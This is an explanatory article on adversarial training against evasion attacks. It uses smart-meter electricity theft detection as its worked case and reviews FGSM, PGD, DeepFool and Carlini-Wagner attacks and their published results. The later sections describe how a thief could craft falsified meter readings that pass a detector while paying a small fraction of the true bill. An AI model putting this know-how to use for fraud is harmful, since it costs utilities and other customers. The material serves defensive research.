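# Adversarial training against evasion attacks, with electricity theft detectors as the worked case

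## Electricity theft detectors and evasion attacks

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers generate inputs that the current model gets wrong, label them correctly, and train the model on them along with the ordinary data. Most of the techniques come from image recognition, but the method applies wherever somebody gains from a model's mistake, as in electricity theft. Utilities use software to check customers' meter readings for signs of fraud, and a customer who controls those readings has a motive to send numbers that the software won't flag. In *Robust Detection of Electricity Theft Against Evasion Attacks in Smart Grids*, Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin cite losses from electricity theft of up to $6 billion a year in the United States and Canada.

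### Meter readings and the Irish dataset

A smart meter records a customer's electricity use over short intervals and sends the readings to the utility, usually every fifteen to thirty minutes according to *EnThM* (2026), a proposal for real-time theft detection. With half-hour intervals, one day of a customer's readings is a row of 48 numbers in kilowatt-hours (kWh), which is the usual input to a theft detector.

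Much of the research uses one public dataset from Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Energy Regulation's *CER Smart Metering Project* (2012). Over 5,000 homes and businesses took part in the trial, and the readings run from July 2009 to December 2010. Paria Jokar's doctoral thesis, which set the pattern for much later work, also used this data. Because the participants had accepted a smart meter and agreed to take part in research, Jokar inferred that all of them reported honestly (Jokar (2015), in *Detection of malicious activities against advanced metering infrastructure in smart grid*). Later studies make the same assumption, which is probably close to true, since a household that meant to steal would have had little reason to volunteer. However, the dataset has no labels to confirm it.

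The Irish Social Science Data Archive, which distributes the data, has told users that they may simulate tampering attacks on it, but has declined to reveal which meters share a feeder (the line that supplies a group of customers). This matters because a utility can meter the total supply to a neighbourhood and compare it with the sum of what the customers report. A persistent gap suggests theft, whatever the individual customers' readings look like. Jokar's full system includes that comparison, but the thesis's accuracy figures cover only the part that classifies consumption patterns, without this check that a real utility might have.

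### From a row of readings to a verdict

A detector is a function *f* that takes the row *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*₄₈) and returns the label normal or theft. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Adjusting the threshold to flag more customers catches more thieves but also accuses more honest customers, so evaluating a detector requires at least two numbers, the share of thieves it catches and the share of honest customers it accuses.

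The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest inputs that it flags. Suppose a utility has 1,000 customers, of whom 20 steal, and its detector flags 18 of the thieves and 49 of the 980 honest customers. The detection rate is 18/20, or 90%, and the false alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%. Although these rates look good, 49 of the 67 customers the utility must now inspect have done nothing wrong. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 94.9%, which is lower than the 98% a detector would get by flagging nobody.

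Jokar worked through the same problem with a real theft rate. In 2001 an Arizona utility checked 550 randomly chosen customers and found definite meter tampering at 0.72% of them. With a detection rate of 94% and a false alarm rate of 11%, only about 6% of alarms would be correct. Jokar's remedy is to wait until the detector has flagged the same customer several times. Requiring three suspicious days lowers the detection rate to 83% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%, and about 85% of alarms are then correct. I would treat this result with caution, because the calculation multiplies the daily rates, which assumes that errors on different days are independent.

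A household with a new baby or new electric heating will look unusual day after day and set off repeated false alarms. Jokar's system handles such lasting changes in a separate step that relies on the neighbourhood meter.

Most studies use customer-days rather than customers as their unit of evaluation, and they often test on data in which at least half the rows are theft. Accuracy on such data is a poor guide to how many inspections would be wasted in the field. The detection and false alarm rates transfer better to the field, provided that real thieves resemble those in the test.

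### Theft classifiers and anomaly detectors

A theft classifier learns from readings labeled honest or fraudulent. An anomaly detector learns only from honest readings and flags whatever departs from them. One common anomaly detector is the auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses a day's readings and then reconstructs them. Because it trains only on honest days, it should reconstruct honest days well and others badly, so a large reconstruction error counts as a sign of theft.

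Jokar compared the two approaches using support vector machines, models that separate classes of data with the widest possible margin. Each of 5,000 customers had a separate model, trained on days reduced to 24 hourly values. Models trained on honest days alone reached an average detection rate of 76% with 29% false alarms, while classifiers trained on both honest and simulated theft days reached 94% with 11% false alarms. The comparison favours the classifiers, because their test days contained the same kinds of theft as their training days. When Jokar trained them on one kind of theft and tested them on all six, they still reached 86% with 16% false alarms, which partly answers this objection.

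The argument for anomaly detectors is that they can catch kinds of theft that nobody has thought to simulate. *XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers as unpredictable against new attacks. It also finds that an anomaly detector's performance depends heavily on its threshold, and that choosing a good threshold takes some knowledge of what theft looks like. For example, Takiddin and colleagues set the threshold of their auto-encoder from a curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, which requires theft samples. In practice, an anomaly detector may therefore still need examples of theft, though fewer than a classifier needs and at a later stage.

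### Six ways to simulate theft

Real examples of theft are hard to get. The best-known dataset with real theft labels comes from the State Grid Corporation of China. *CTGAN–ENN Resampling for Imbalanced Electricity Theft Detection* (Radeef, Yussof and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering 42,372 customers, 3,615 of them labelled as thieves, with about a quarter of the values missing. The dataset also has only one reading per day, so it doesn't show how consumption varies within a day. This may make theft harder to detect. When Jokar reduced the Irish data to one reading a day for 100 customers, detection fell to 62.1% and false alarms rose to 28%, compared with 93.1% and 11% with twelve readings a day. *Deep Auto-encoder-based Anomaly Detection of Electricity Theft Cyber-attacks in Smart Grids* (Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues) gives the shortage of theft data as a reason to train on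 honest customers alone.

Jokar instead made theft samples from honest ones. A thief wants either to report less consumption than the true amount or to report it as occurring in cheaper hours. A function can represent either kind of theft by turning an honest row of readings into a false one whose total is no higher. Six such functions have become standard.

| Function | Reported reading at time *t* | Parameters in Jokar's version |
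|---|---|---|
| Constant fraction | α*x*ₜ | one α for the whole day, drawn between 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Varying fraction | βₜ*x*ₜ | a new βₜ for each reading, same range |
| Zeros for a period | 0 inside the period, *x*ₜ outside | random start, at least four hours |
| Daily mean | mean(*x*) | none |
| Fraction of the mean | βₜ·mean(*x*) | a new βₜ for each reading, same range |
| Reversed day | the day's readings in reverse order | none |

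Jokar lists the fourth and fifth in the opposite order, so "attack 4" can mean different things in different papers.

Suppose a customer's meter takes six readings in a day: 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 1.4 and 0.8 kWh, for a total of 3.6 kWh. The constant-fraction attack with α = 0.5 changes them to 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, which lowers the total to 1.8. The reversal attack changes them to 0.8, 1.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which leaves the total at 3.6. Reversal therefore saves nothing under a flat tariff. But if electricity costs 30 cents per kWh in the last two intervals and 15 in the others, the bill is 87 cents for the true readings, 43.5 for the halved readings and 60 for the reversed readings.

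No detector of this sort can be perfect. Halving every reading preserves the shape of the day's consumption, and a customer who really used half as much would send the same readings. Reversing the order of the day's readings is easier to detect, at least for customers with regular habits, because it moves the evening peak to the early morning.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

None of the six functions depends on the detector, so they describe a thief who picks a rule for falsifying readings without adapting it to the detector. A more careful thief would adjust the false readings until the detector classified them as normal. An adversarial sample (many papers write "adversarial example") is an input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. An evasion attack feeds such samples to a trained detector so that theft passes as normal.

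Evasion leaves the detector unchanged, whereas poisoning corrupts the data from which it learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment. The distinction can blur when a utility keeps retraining on incoming readings. Jokar describes a customer who lowers the reported figures little by little, so that each new day enters the honest training set and the model gradually learns to treat a fraudulent level as normal. Jokar's countermeasure is to look for a long downward trend in that customer's history whenever the neighbourhood total doesn't add up. Adversarial training defends against evasion and assumes that the honest part of the training data has not been poisoned.

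How well an evasion attack works depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, as an insider at a utility might. NIST treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of the model's internals but, under NIST's definition, can submit queries and observe the answers. An electricity thief would learn little from this, because a utility does not report the detector's result for each day's readings.

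Black-box attacks are practical because samples made against one model tend to fool another, a property called transfer. The thief trains a substitute detector, makes samples that pass it, and sends those to the utility. The substitute need not share the real detector's design. In *XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, the attacker trains ordinary neural networks on different data to attack a detector built on other principles. Thieves can easily find the materials for a substitute, including public meter data and six published theft functions.

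The label "black-box" can be misleading, though. Li, Yang and Sun (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI*, gave their black-box attacker a separate training set, but they sampled it from the same Irish records as the utility's and applied the same six functions. NIST counts access to identically distributed data among the assumptions of a gray-box attack, which lies between white-box and black-box. A thief with data from another country might evade detection less often.

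Li and colleagues define the thief's problem as finding the row of readings *a* with the smallest total, subject to *f*(*a*) = normal and no negative readings. This is a search for the detector's weakest point, whereas a detection rate on simulated theft is an average over random draws, so a detector can score well on simulated theft and still be easy to evade. One of their networks classified 97.5% of simulated rows correctly, with 2.58% false alarms. Yet rows crafted to fool a substitute model evaded it more than 90% of the time while reporting about 2.9 kWh a day, compared with an average of 32.05 kWh for honest rows.

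No defence can stop all evasion, because a thief who reports 99.999% of their true consumption will almost always go undetected. Li and colleagues therefore aim only to raise the total consumption that a thief must report, and pay for, to evade detection. A retrained detector has to do that without flagging so many honest customers that the utility stops acting on its alarms.

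## Where adversarial training came from

The idea of training a detector on the attacks that would beat it predates the deep networks that made it famous. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, traces the field back to spam filters in 2004.

### Spam filters and malicious PDF files

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and named fraud detection as another case. Their filter gave each word a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, added up the weights and compared the total with a threshold. The spammer looks for the changes that take the least effort to bring the total under the threshold. In the simplest version, the spammer may add up to 20 words to a message, and does best by adding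 the words most typical of legitimate mail.

On a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter that allowed for the attack missed 93. False alarms fell from two to none, because a spammer who always adds words rarely sends unaltered spam, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be legitimate.

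Biggio and Roli liken this method to adversarial training, though the resemblance is loose. For each incoming message, the filter calculated which spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and raised the probability of spam accordingly. The calculation needs an exact model of the spammer. The method also assumes that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns, neither reached a stable strategy. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, the filter stopped treating them as signs of it, and the spammer used them again a round later. A detector that learns only from the latest attack can lose its protection against the one before.

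These early attacks targeted linear classifiers, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. Biggio and Roli quote Šrndić and Laskov, who attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. The most aggressive strategy they could devise got only 0.025% of the files past the detector, but it was a strategy suited to linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov then co-wrote *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013), which describes a better attack. It follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the detector's score fastest. Starting from a malicious file, the attack takes small steps that lower the score, and pulls the sample back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit.

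The detectors in this experiment counted keywords in PDF files. An attacker can easily add keywords but can't safely remove them. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine almost every time, and an attacker who trained a substitute detector on only 100 files did nearly as well. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first because their score was almost flat around many of the malicious files, so the attack had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the sample towards known legitimate files, the attack got past the neural networks too.

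In their conclusion, they suggest but don't test adding the generated attack samples to the training set, among other remedies, and they warn that this would probably cause more false alarms.

### The smallest change that fools a network

Around the same time, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) arrived at gradient-based attacks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though they were interested in what image classifiers learn rather than in security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the label the classifier gave it. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see the background or the object itself change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

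Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an image whose *m* pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and *l* a wrong label. The problem is to find the change *r* that

minimises ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Li and colleagues' electricity thief faces a similar problem, but minimises the reported consumption instead of the size of the change.

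The exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise *c*‖*r*‖ + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*) subject to *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is small when the network favours the label *l*, and the constant *c* sets the weight given to the size of the change. They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves and keeps every pixel within its range. They then searched for a value of *c* that gave a small change while still producing the label *l*. For a neural network, the result is only approximate, so a smaller change may exist. The method is also slow because each sample requires its own optimisation.

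The procedure worked on every image they tried, for all the networks they studied. Most of the measurements come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 × 28 pixels. An average change of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to reduce a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable, left accuracy at 51%.

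Some of the samples also transferred to other networks. The table gives the error rates of four of the models on altered training images. The linear classifier has no hidden layers, and the last model is a classifier built on an auto-encoder.

| Samples made against | Average change per pixel | Error of linear classifier | Error of network with two layers of 100 units | Error of network with two layers of 200 units | Error of auto-encoder classifier |
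|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Two layers of 100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Two layers of 200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Auto-encoder classifier | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| None (unaltered images) | 0 | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

Szegedy and colleagues describe the share of samples that transfer as relatively large. That seems generous for the three neural networks, where it ranges from 2% to about 20%, although random noise has almost no effect on them. Samples made against the larger network fool the smaller one three times as often as the reverse.

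The rates are low partly because each sample was changed just enough to cross its own model's decision boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary will often still classify it correctly. In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Test images altered to fool the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the same alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

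The 43% figure matters more for security, because an attacker facing an unseen detector has no reason to stop changing a sample once it crosses a substitute's decision boundary. According to Biggio and Roli, the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial samples should be minimally perturbed.

### A pool of adversarial samples

Because the samples transferred, Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the flaws these samples exposed were not specific to one model, and that training on the samples might produce better networks. They tried this on MNIST with a small network that had two hidden layers of 100 units each. They trained it on the original images and a pool of adversarial samples, replacing random parts of the pool with new samples throughout training. The network also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

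Its test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with careful use of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Compared with dropout, it misclassified roughly ten fewer of the 10,000 test images. Szegedy and colleagues called the results preliminary.

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. The improvement appeared only when the researchers generated adversarial samples for each layer's output and used them to train all the layers above it. They kept a separate pool of samples for each layer and alternated between the pools. Samples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input or the lower layers. But an attacker can change a network's internal numbers only through the input, so the samples that helped most may not correspond to any image, in which case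 no one could use them in an attack.

Szegedy and colleagues compared their scheme to hard-negative mining, an established computer vision technique in which developers search the training set for examples that the current model wrongly gives a low probability, then retrain with more emphasis on them. Both methods focus training on the current model's weaknesses, but mining only selects existing examples, while adversarial training makes new ones. With a theft detector, mining would pick out the simulated theft days that the detector missed. Adversarial training would take a theft day that the detector caught and alter the readings until the detector missed it.

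They also contrasted the scheme with the random distortions that developers of image classifiers often add to training data. Those distortions come from the same distribution throughout training, whereas adversarial samples change as the model changes.

All the error rates in this experiment are for unaltered test images. Szegedy and colleagues reported no new attack on the retrained network, so their results give no evidence that it had become harder to fool. Adversarial training began as a regulariser, a technique that helps a model do better on new, ordinary data, and its value as a defence was still untested.

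### The linear explanation

It was also unclear why a network that classifies new images well should fail on images that look the same. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial samples might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but which a random draw will practically never hit. They and others suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused the failures.

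Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear rather than too nonlinear. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score *w*·*x*. If each input value can change by at most ε, the score moves furthest when every value changes by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, it moves by ε*mn*. This movement grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

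Suppose a linear theft detector reads 48 half-hourly values and its weights have an average size of 0.5 per kWh. Changing one reading by 0.05 kWh moves the score by about 0.025, and changing all 48 by that amount, each in the worst direction, moves it by 1.2. If the directions were random and the weights were all of similar size, the changes would mostly cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.17.

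Neural networks aren't linear, but many of their components are nearly so, because developers chose them to be easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear models to work on networks as well. They called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the loss that training minimises, θ are the model's parameters and *y* is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. FGSM keeps only the signs of these responses and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs one gradient calculation, which the software used for training can already do, whereas L-BFGS needs a full optimisation.

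With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A maxout network, a neural network built from nearly linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, so people can still read the digits after each pixel changes by up to a quarter of its full range.

The linear view also offered a reason for transfer. If the effect of a change depends on its direction, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that hurts one model should hurt another. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave samples made against the maxout network to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The radial basis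 function network, which is much less linear, matched the maxout network's wrong digit in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. These results fit the explanation, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't account for all the mistakes that models share.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument unconvincing. They pointed out that the score *w*·*x* also grows with the number of inputs, so the perturbation's effect need not grow relative to it. When they enlarged the MNIST digits to 200 × 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were as visible as before. They also constructed two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial samples. Half of each image is noise, and the other half is black in one class and white in the other, so crossing the boundary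 from the black class means turning the black half visibly grey. In their account, adversarial samples arise when the boundary lies close to the data, which can happen if the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary.

These objections show that linearity and a large number of inputs are not sufficient. No explanation has won general acceptance since. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial samples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with each other. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition is enough to make small artificial networks vulnerable, and that models trained on similar data develop similar interference, which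 would explain transfer. They present this as a complement to the older accounts. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still describes the origin of adversarial samples as an open question. Whatever the explanation, FGSM works as long as the loss keeps rising in roughly the same direction over a distance of ε.

### Training on FGSM samples

A cheap attack made it practical to generate new samples at every step of training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an average of two losses:

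*J̃*(θ, *x*, *y*) = α*J*(θ, *x*, *y*) + (1 − α)*J*(θ, *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*)), *y*)

The first term is the loss on the clean image and the second is the loss on its FGSM version, both with the correct label *y*. They set α to 0.5, which weights the terms equally, and didn't explore other values because this first guess worked well. The samples always target the current version of the model, as in the earlier experiment with the pool. Altering the input usually worked better than altering the hidden layers, though Szegedy and colleagues had found the opposite with a different type of network.

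They too began with ordinary test error. Adversarial training reduced it from 0.94% to 0.84% for a maxout network that already used dropout. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial validation samples to decide when to stop training. The average test error over five runs was 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for the larger network without adversarial training. The best rival method had an error of 0.79%, which is not meaningfully different from 0.782%.

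Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, also used adversarial training as a regulariser, but dropped the clean images and trained on FGSM samples alone. On MNIST, a network with two layers of 800 rectified linear units reached a test error of 0.78%, compared with a published 1.40% for ordinary training of a network the same size. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the benefit depended on how Nøkland prepared the images. With the simpler preparation, a convolutional network's error rose from 15.65% to 17.09%.

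Unlike Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked the retrained network. Its error on FGSM samples was 17.9%, down from 89.4% without adversarial training. A control experiment suggests that the improvement came from the choice of direction and not merely from training on altered images. Networks trained on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still had an error of 86.2% on FGSM samples. With noise drawn evenly from the range between −ε and ε, the error was 90.4%. Random changes tend to cancel out, as in the example with 48 readings, so they seldom produce difficult training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as hard example mining among noisy inputs, since it trains only on the noise that the model handles worst.

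The remaining mistakes were still made with high confidence, averaging 81.4%. A detector with that weakness would be hard to fix by moving its threshold, because many of the attacks it missed would lie well inside the region it classifies as normal.

The 17.9% figure also seems to understate the retrained network's vulnerability. FGSM samples made against the original network fooled the retrained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than samples made with full knowledge of the retrained network. An attacker who knows the model should never do worse than one who doesn't, because both can use the same samples. A single gradient step evidently missed some of the retrained network's weak points. Because the test used the same attack as the training, it couldn't show how well the network would resist a stronger one.

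FGSM training in this form has since been superseded. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on FGSM samples with a large ε had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps within the same budget. They trained on PGD samples instead.

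## Making adversarial samples from meter readings

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the attacks its developers simulate, so they have to decide what the attacker can do before they generate any samples. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a set of allowed changes to each input. For images, the usual set contains every change that moves no pixel by more than the perturbation budget ε, on the grounds that larger changes would be visible. Nobody inspects meter readings by eye, so for electricity theft, developers have to base the set on what the thief can do and wants to achieve.

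The attacks in this section all assume a thief who can rewrite the meter readings. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) distinguishes attackers who feed data directly into a model from attackers who must act through a sensor such as a camera. A thief who has hacked a smart meter feeds data directly and can choose all 48 readings. A thief who wires an electric heater around the meter cannot choose them, because each reading falls by whatever the heater uses.

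### A small bill instead of a small change

The thief that Li and colleagues describe wants the smallest possible bill, not the smallest change to the readings. In symbols, the thief looks for the row *a* that solves

minimise *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₄₈ subject to *f*(*a*) = normal and *a*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*

The customer's true consumption doesn't appear in this problem, because the thief doesn't need to disguise a particular day's readings and can use any row that keeps the bill low and gets past the detector.

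The smallest change that gets a thief past a detector may not give the lowest bill. Suppose a toy detector takes two readings, *x*₁ for the daytime and *x*₂ for the evening, and classifies a row as normal when *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ is at least 6. A thief who reports 1 kWh for each gets a score of 4, so the detector flags the row. The nearest row that passes, by straight-line distance, is (1.2, 1.6), which totals 2.8 kWh. If the thief raises both readings equally, as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would, the row becomes (1.5, 1.5) and the total is 3 kWh. The cheapest row that passes is (0, 2), which totals only 2 kWh. It is more than twice as far from (1, 1) as the nearest passing row, so a developer who generated only small changes to (1, 1) might never train on it.

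Anderson and Yu, in *Learning to Steal Electricity in Power Distribution Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the energy stolen over a period while keeping the detector's anomaly score below a limit the thief considers safe. Madhavarapu, Bhattacharjee and Das, in *A Generative Model for Evasion Attacks in Smart Grid*, fix the average amount stolen and look for the least suspicious way to spread it over the hours. Both formulations trade profit against risk, as Li and colleagues' does, but the three produce different samples. Li and colleagues' thief steals nearly everything, while Madhavarapu and colleagues' thief can steal a moderate amount every hour for a month.

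### Constraints on valid readings

Li and colleagues set any negative meter reading to zero after each step of an attack. Kurakin and colleagues similarly keep every pixel value between 0 and 255.

A theft sample should also save the thief money, which a limit on the change to each reading doesn't guarantee. With a budget of 0.1 kWh per reading, the day's total can rise by as much as 4.8 kWh, more than a tenth of the 32.05 kWh in Li and colleagues' average honest day. A thief who began by hiding a tenth of the day's consumption could therefore end up reporting more than the true amount. Such a sample isn't theft under a flat tariff, and labelling it as theft would train the detector to raise false alarms. It is safer to compare each finished sample with the honest day it was made from, where there is one.

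If prices vary during the day, the comparison should use the bill rather than the total. *SearchFromFree* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2020), a shorter account of the same research, treats the bill as roughly proportional to the total. This is a reasonable approximation for a thief who reports almost nothing, but it misses the reversal attack, which lowers the bill without changing the total.

The rule against negative values has to apply to the original kilowatt-hours, not the rescaled data. Takiddin and colleagues rescale their training data to a mean of zero and a variance of one before passing it to the detector, so zero stands for an average reading. Setting negative values to zero on that scale would turn every below-average reading into an average one.

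Readings can satisfy all these conditions and still look odd beside the neighbours'. Madhavarapu and colleagues attacked a detector that rates each meter by how often its readings fall within one, two or three standard deviations of the average for all meters in that hour. Their attack chooses how much to remove each hour so that the false readings stay close to this average, while keeping the mean theft over the month at a set level. They used hourly data from 220 houses in Texas. They assumed that the attacker had the training data and knew the model, but could see current readings only from the meters they controlled. The attack also degraded two other detectors that, like the first, sort readings into bins. Its samples are probably more realistic than rows close to zero, but making them requires knowing roughly what the neighbours will use.

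### Gradient attacks and their signs

Papers write gradient attacks with different signs, which makes it easy to program one backwards. The convention here is to add the gradient of the loss for the true label, theft, which raises the loss and lowers the probability of theft that the detector assigns to the row. Subtracting the gradient of the loss for the target label, normal, gives the same sign-based step, because with only two labels and the usual cross-entropy loss the two gradients point in opposite directions. Kurakin and colleagues use both forms on images, adding to push an image away from its true label and subtracting to push it towards a chosen wrong one.

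Li and colleagues add the gradient for the label theft. Takiddin and colleagues subtract it, although they define *y* as the true label and say the result maximises the loss. Their formula, applied literally, would make a theft row easier to detect. This may only be a notation error, but a developer who copied it would train on samples that are too easy and might conclude that the detector was robust. A quick check is whether the detector's theft score falls after one small step.

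The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, replaces the single large step of FGSM with many small ones:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*ₖ, *y*)))

Here α is the size of one step, and the clip function keeps every value within ε of its starting point and inside the valid range. BIM recalculates the gradient at each step, so it can follow a loss that curves. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, BIM produced better adversarial samples than FGSM for budgets below 48 on the 255-point pixel scale. Kurakin and colleagues note that neither method guarantees a misclassification.

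Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, then projects the sample back into the set of allowed changes. That set can have any shape, so it can limit the bill as well as each reading. PGD usually starts from a random point within the set. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses were very similar, but the samples lay about as far apart as random points would. A developer can therefore make many distinct training samples of about equal strength from one theft day.

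DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier, for which the answer is exact. If the score is *g*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* and the label changes where *g* is zero, the smallest change is

*r* = −*g*(*x*)*w* / ‖*w*‖₂²

which moves the input straight to the boundary. For a neural network, DeepFool treats the score as linear around the current point, makes this move, and repeats the calculation until the label changes. The result is usually close to the smallest possible change, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

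The Carlini-Wagner attack combines the size of the change and the detector's verdict in one quantity. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built three versions that measure size differently: by the number of values changed, by straight-line distance, or by the largest single change. For a theft detector, *XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks* gives an objective that amounts to

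minimise *D*(*x*, *x* + δ) + *r* · (*Z*ₜₕₑ𝒻ₜ − *Z*ₙₒᵣₘₐₗ)

where *D* is the size of the change δ, the two *Z* values are the network's raw scores for the altered row, and *r* is a weight. It resembles the penalty that Szegedy and colleagues used, with a difference between scores in place of the training loss. The attack can also produce samples that a model misclassifies with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner recommend these for testing whether attacks on an undefended model transfer to a defended one.

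### Attacks on three undefended detectors

Li and colleagues drew two datasets, one for the utility and one for the attacker, from over 2.5 million records. Each held 180,000 daily records, half of them simulated theft, and the two shared some rows but were mostly different. They trained three networks on each dataset: a feed-forward network, which treats the readings as a plain list; a convolutional network, which detects local patterns; and a recurrent network, which processes the readings in order. The attacker's networks had different layer sizes from the utility's.

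Each attack began with a row of readings close to zero. The utility's networks flagged all 1,000 of these starting rows, so any success came from the attack's changes. The table gives the share of finished rows that the detector classified as normal, with their average daily total.

| | Feed-forward | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on simulated theft | 86.9% | 93.49% | 97.5% |
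| False alarm rate | 10.01% | 7.79% | 2.58% |
| FGSM, black-box | 100% at 1.4 kWh | 32% at best | over 90% at 2.9 kWh |
| DeepFool, white-box | 100% at 0.94 kWh | 100% at 0.23 kWh | 100% at 0.02 kWh |
| DeepFool, black-box | 82.6% at 1.14 kWh | 0% | 0% |
| SearchFromFree, black-box | nearly 100% at about 1 kWh | over 70% below 4 kWh | mostly over 70% below 3 kWh |

For comparison, Li and colleagues also tested a thief who multiplied honest readings by a constant. To evade detection more than 65% of the time, this thief had to report over 20 kWh a day. Another thief sent random readings, drawn evenly between zero and a maximum, and the convolutional and recurrent networks detected over 95% of them. The gradient attacks therefore let a thief evade detection while paying a small fraction of an honest bill, instead of more than half.

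FGSM got past the recurrent network, which was the most accurate, far more often than the convolutional one. Even in the white-box case, where the attacker has full knowledge of the network, FGSM got only about 44% of rows past the convolutional network. DeepFool got every row past it in the same case, so the network resisted FGSM because a one-step attack is weak.

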